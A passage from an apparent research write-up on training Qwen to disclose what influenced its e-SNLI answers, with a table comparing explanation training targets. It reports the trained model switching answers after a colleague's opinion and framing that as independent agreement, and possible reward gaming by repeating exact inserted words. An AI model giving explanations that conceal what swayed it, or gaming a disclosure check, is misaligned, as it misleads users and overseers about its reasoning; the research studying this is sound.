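Matching words is a crude test of disclosure. In one e-SNLI item, a bicyclist is riding down the road, and the hypothesis is that he is fixing his bike. Qwen answered "no", but when told that a colleague had said the answer was C (neutral), it switched to C. The version trained on opinions gave an ordinary argument for neutral and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the reward, but a reader would think Qwen had considered the question and happened to agree with the colleague, not that the colleague's opinion had changed its answer.

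The test can also miss a disclosure. In another item, the researchers changed "doing a shoot" in the second sentence to "smilingly doing a shoot", which changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "neutral". Before any training, Qwen explained that the second sentence introduces the idea of smiling, which the first doesn't mention. This explanation identified the cause quite clearly but received no reward because it lacked the exact word "smilingly". The version trained on opinions gave nearly the same explanation, included the word, and received the reward. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from a habit of repeating exact words.

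The researchers also looked for cruder tricks. After training, explanations didn't copy more of the prompt, which is evidence against wholesale copying, but they did get shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to mention a harmless word by accident, but it may leave out context that a reader needs. The researchers didn't ask people to rate the explanations, so it's unknown whether the explanations became less convincing.

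### How these targets differ from human-written ones

The table compares the training targets for a model that labels the guitar item a contradiction only because of the word "sleeping". The honest explanation is "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'", and the human-sounding one is "Nobody can play the guitar while sleeping."

| Target | Does it depend on the model's own behavior? | Which explanation does it favor? |
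|---|---|---|
| Human-written explanations | No | The human-sounding one |
| MARIO | Only through whether the answer is correct | The one that better supports the gold label, so probably the human-sounding one |
| FRODO | No, the preferred texts are fixed in advance | The human-sounding one, though the second model learns to answer from it |
| The observer game | Yes, through its answers | Whichever helps the observer more, with a further loss that favors human wording |
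| The model's most faithful reasoning | Yes, through how much its answers depend on its steps | Either, if the answer depends on it |
| Words with measured influence | Yes, through the influence of each word | The honest one, reduced to the word "sleeping" |
| Disclosure of insertions | Yes, if "sleeping" was the insertion | Neither, since both contain the word |

Only the measured-influence target clearly favors the honest explanation, but it replaces sentences with single words. A single word can show a developer where to look, but not whether the model compared "sleeping" with the guitar or ignored the premise. Human-written explanations can express that difference, and researchers have reused the same e-SNLI sentences for every model since 2018. Targets based on behavior need new measurements for each model, and they cover only the influences that someone thought to vary. In the disclosure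 experiments, the researchers inserted words and opinions but left the rest of each item unchanged. That training therefore doesn't reward the model for reporting the influence of a word like "sleeping" if it was already in the hypothesis.
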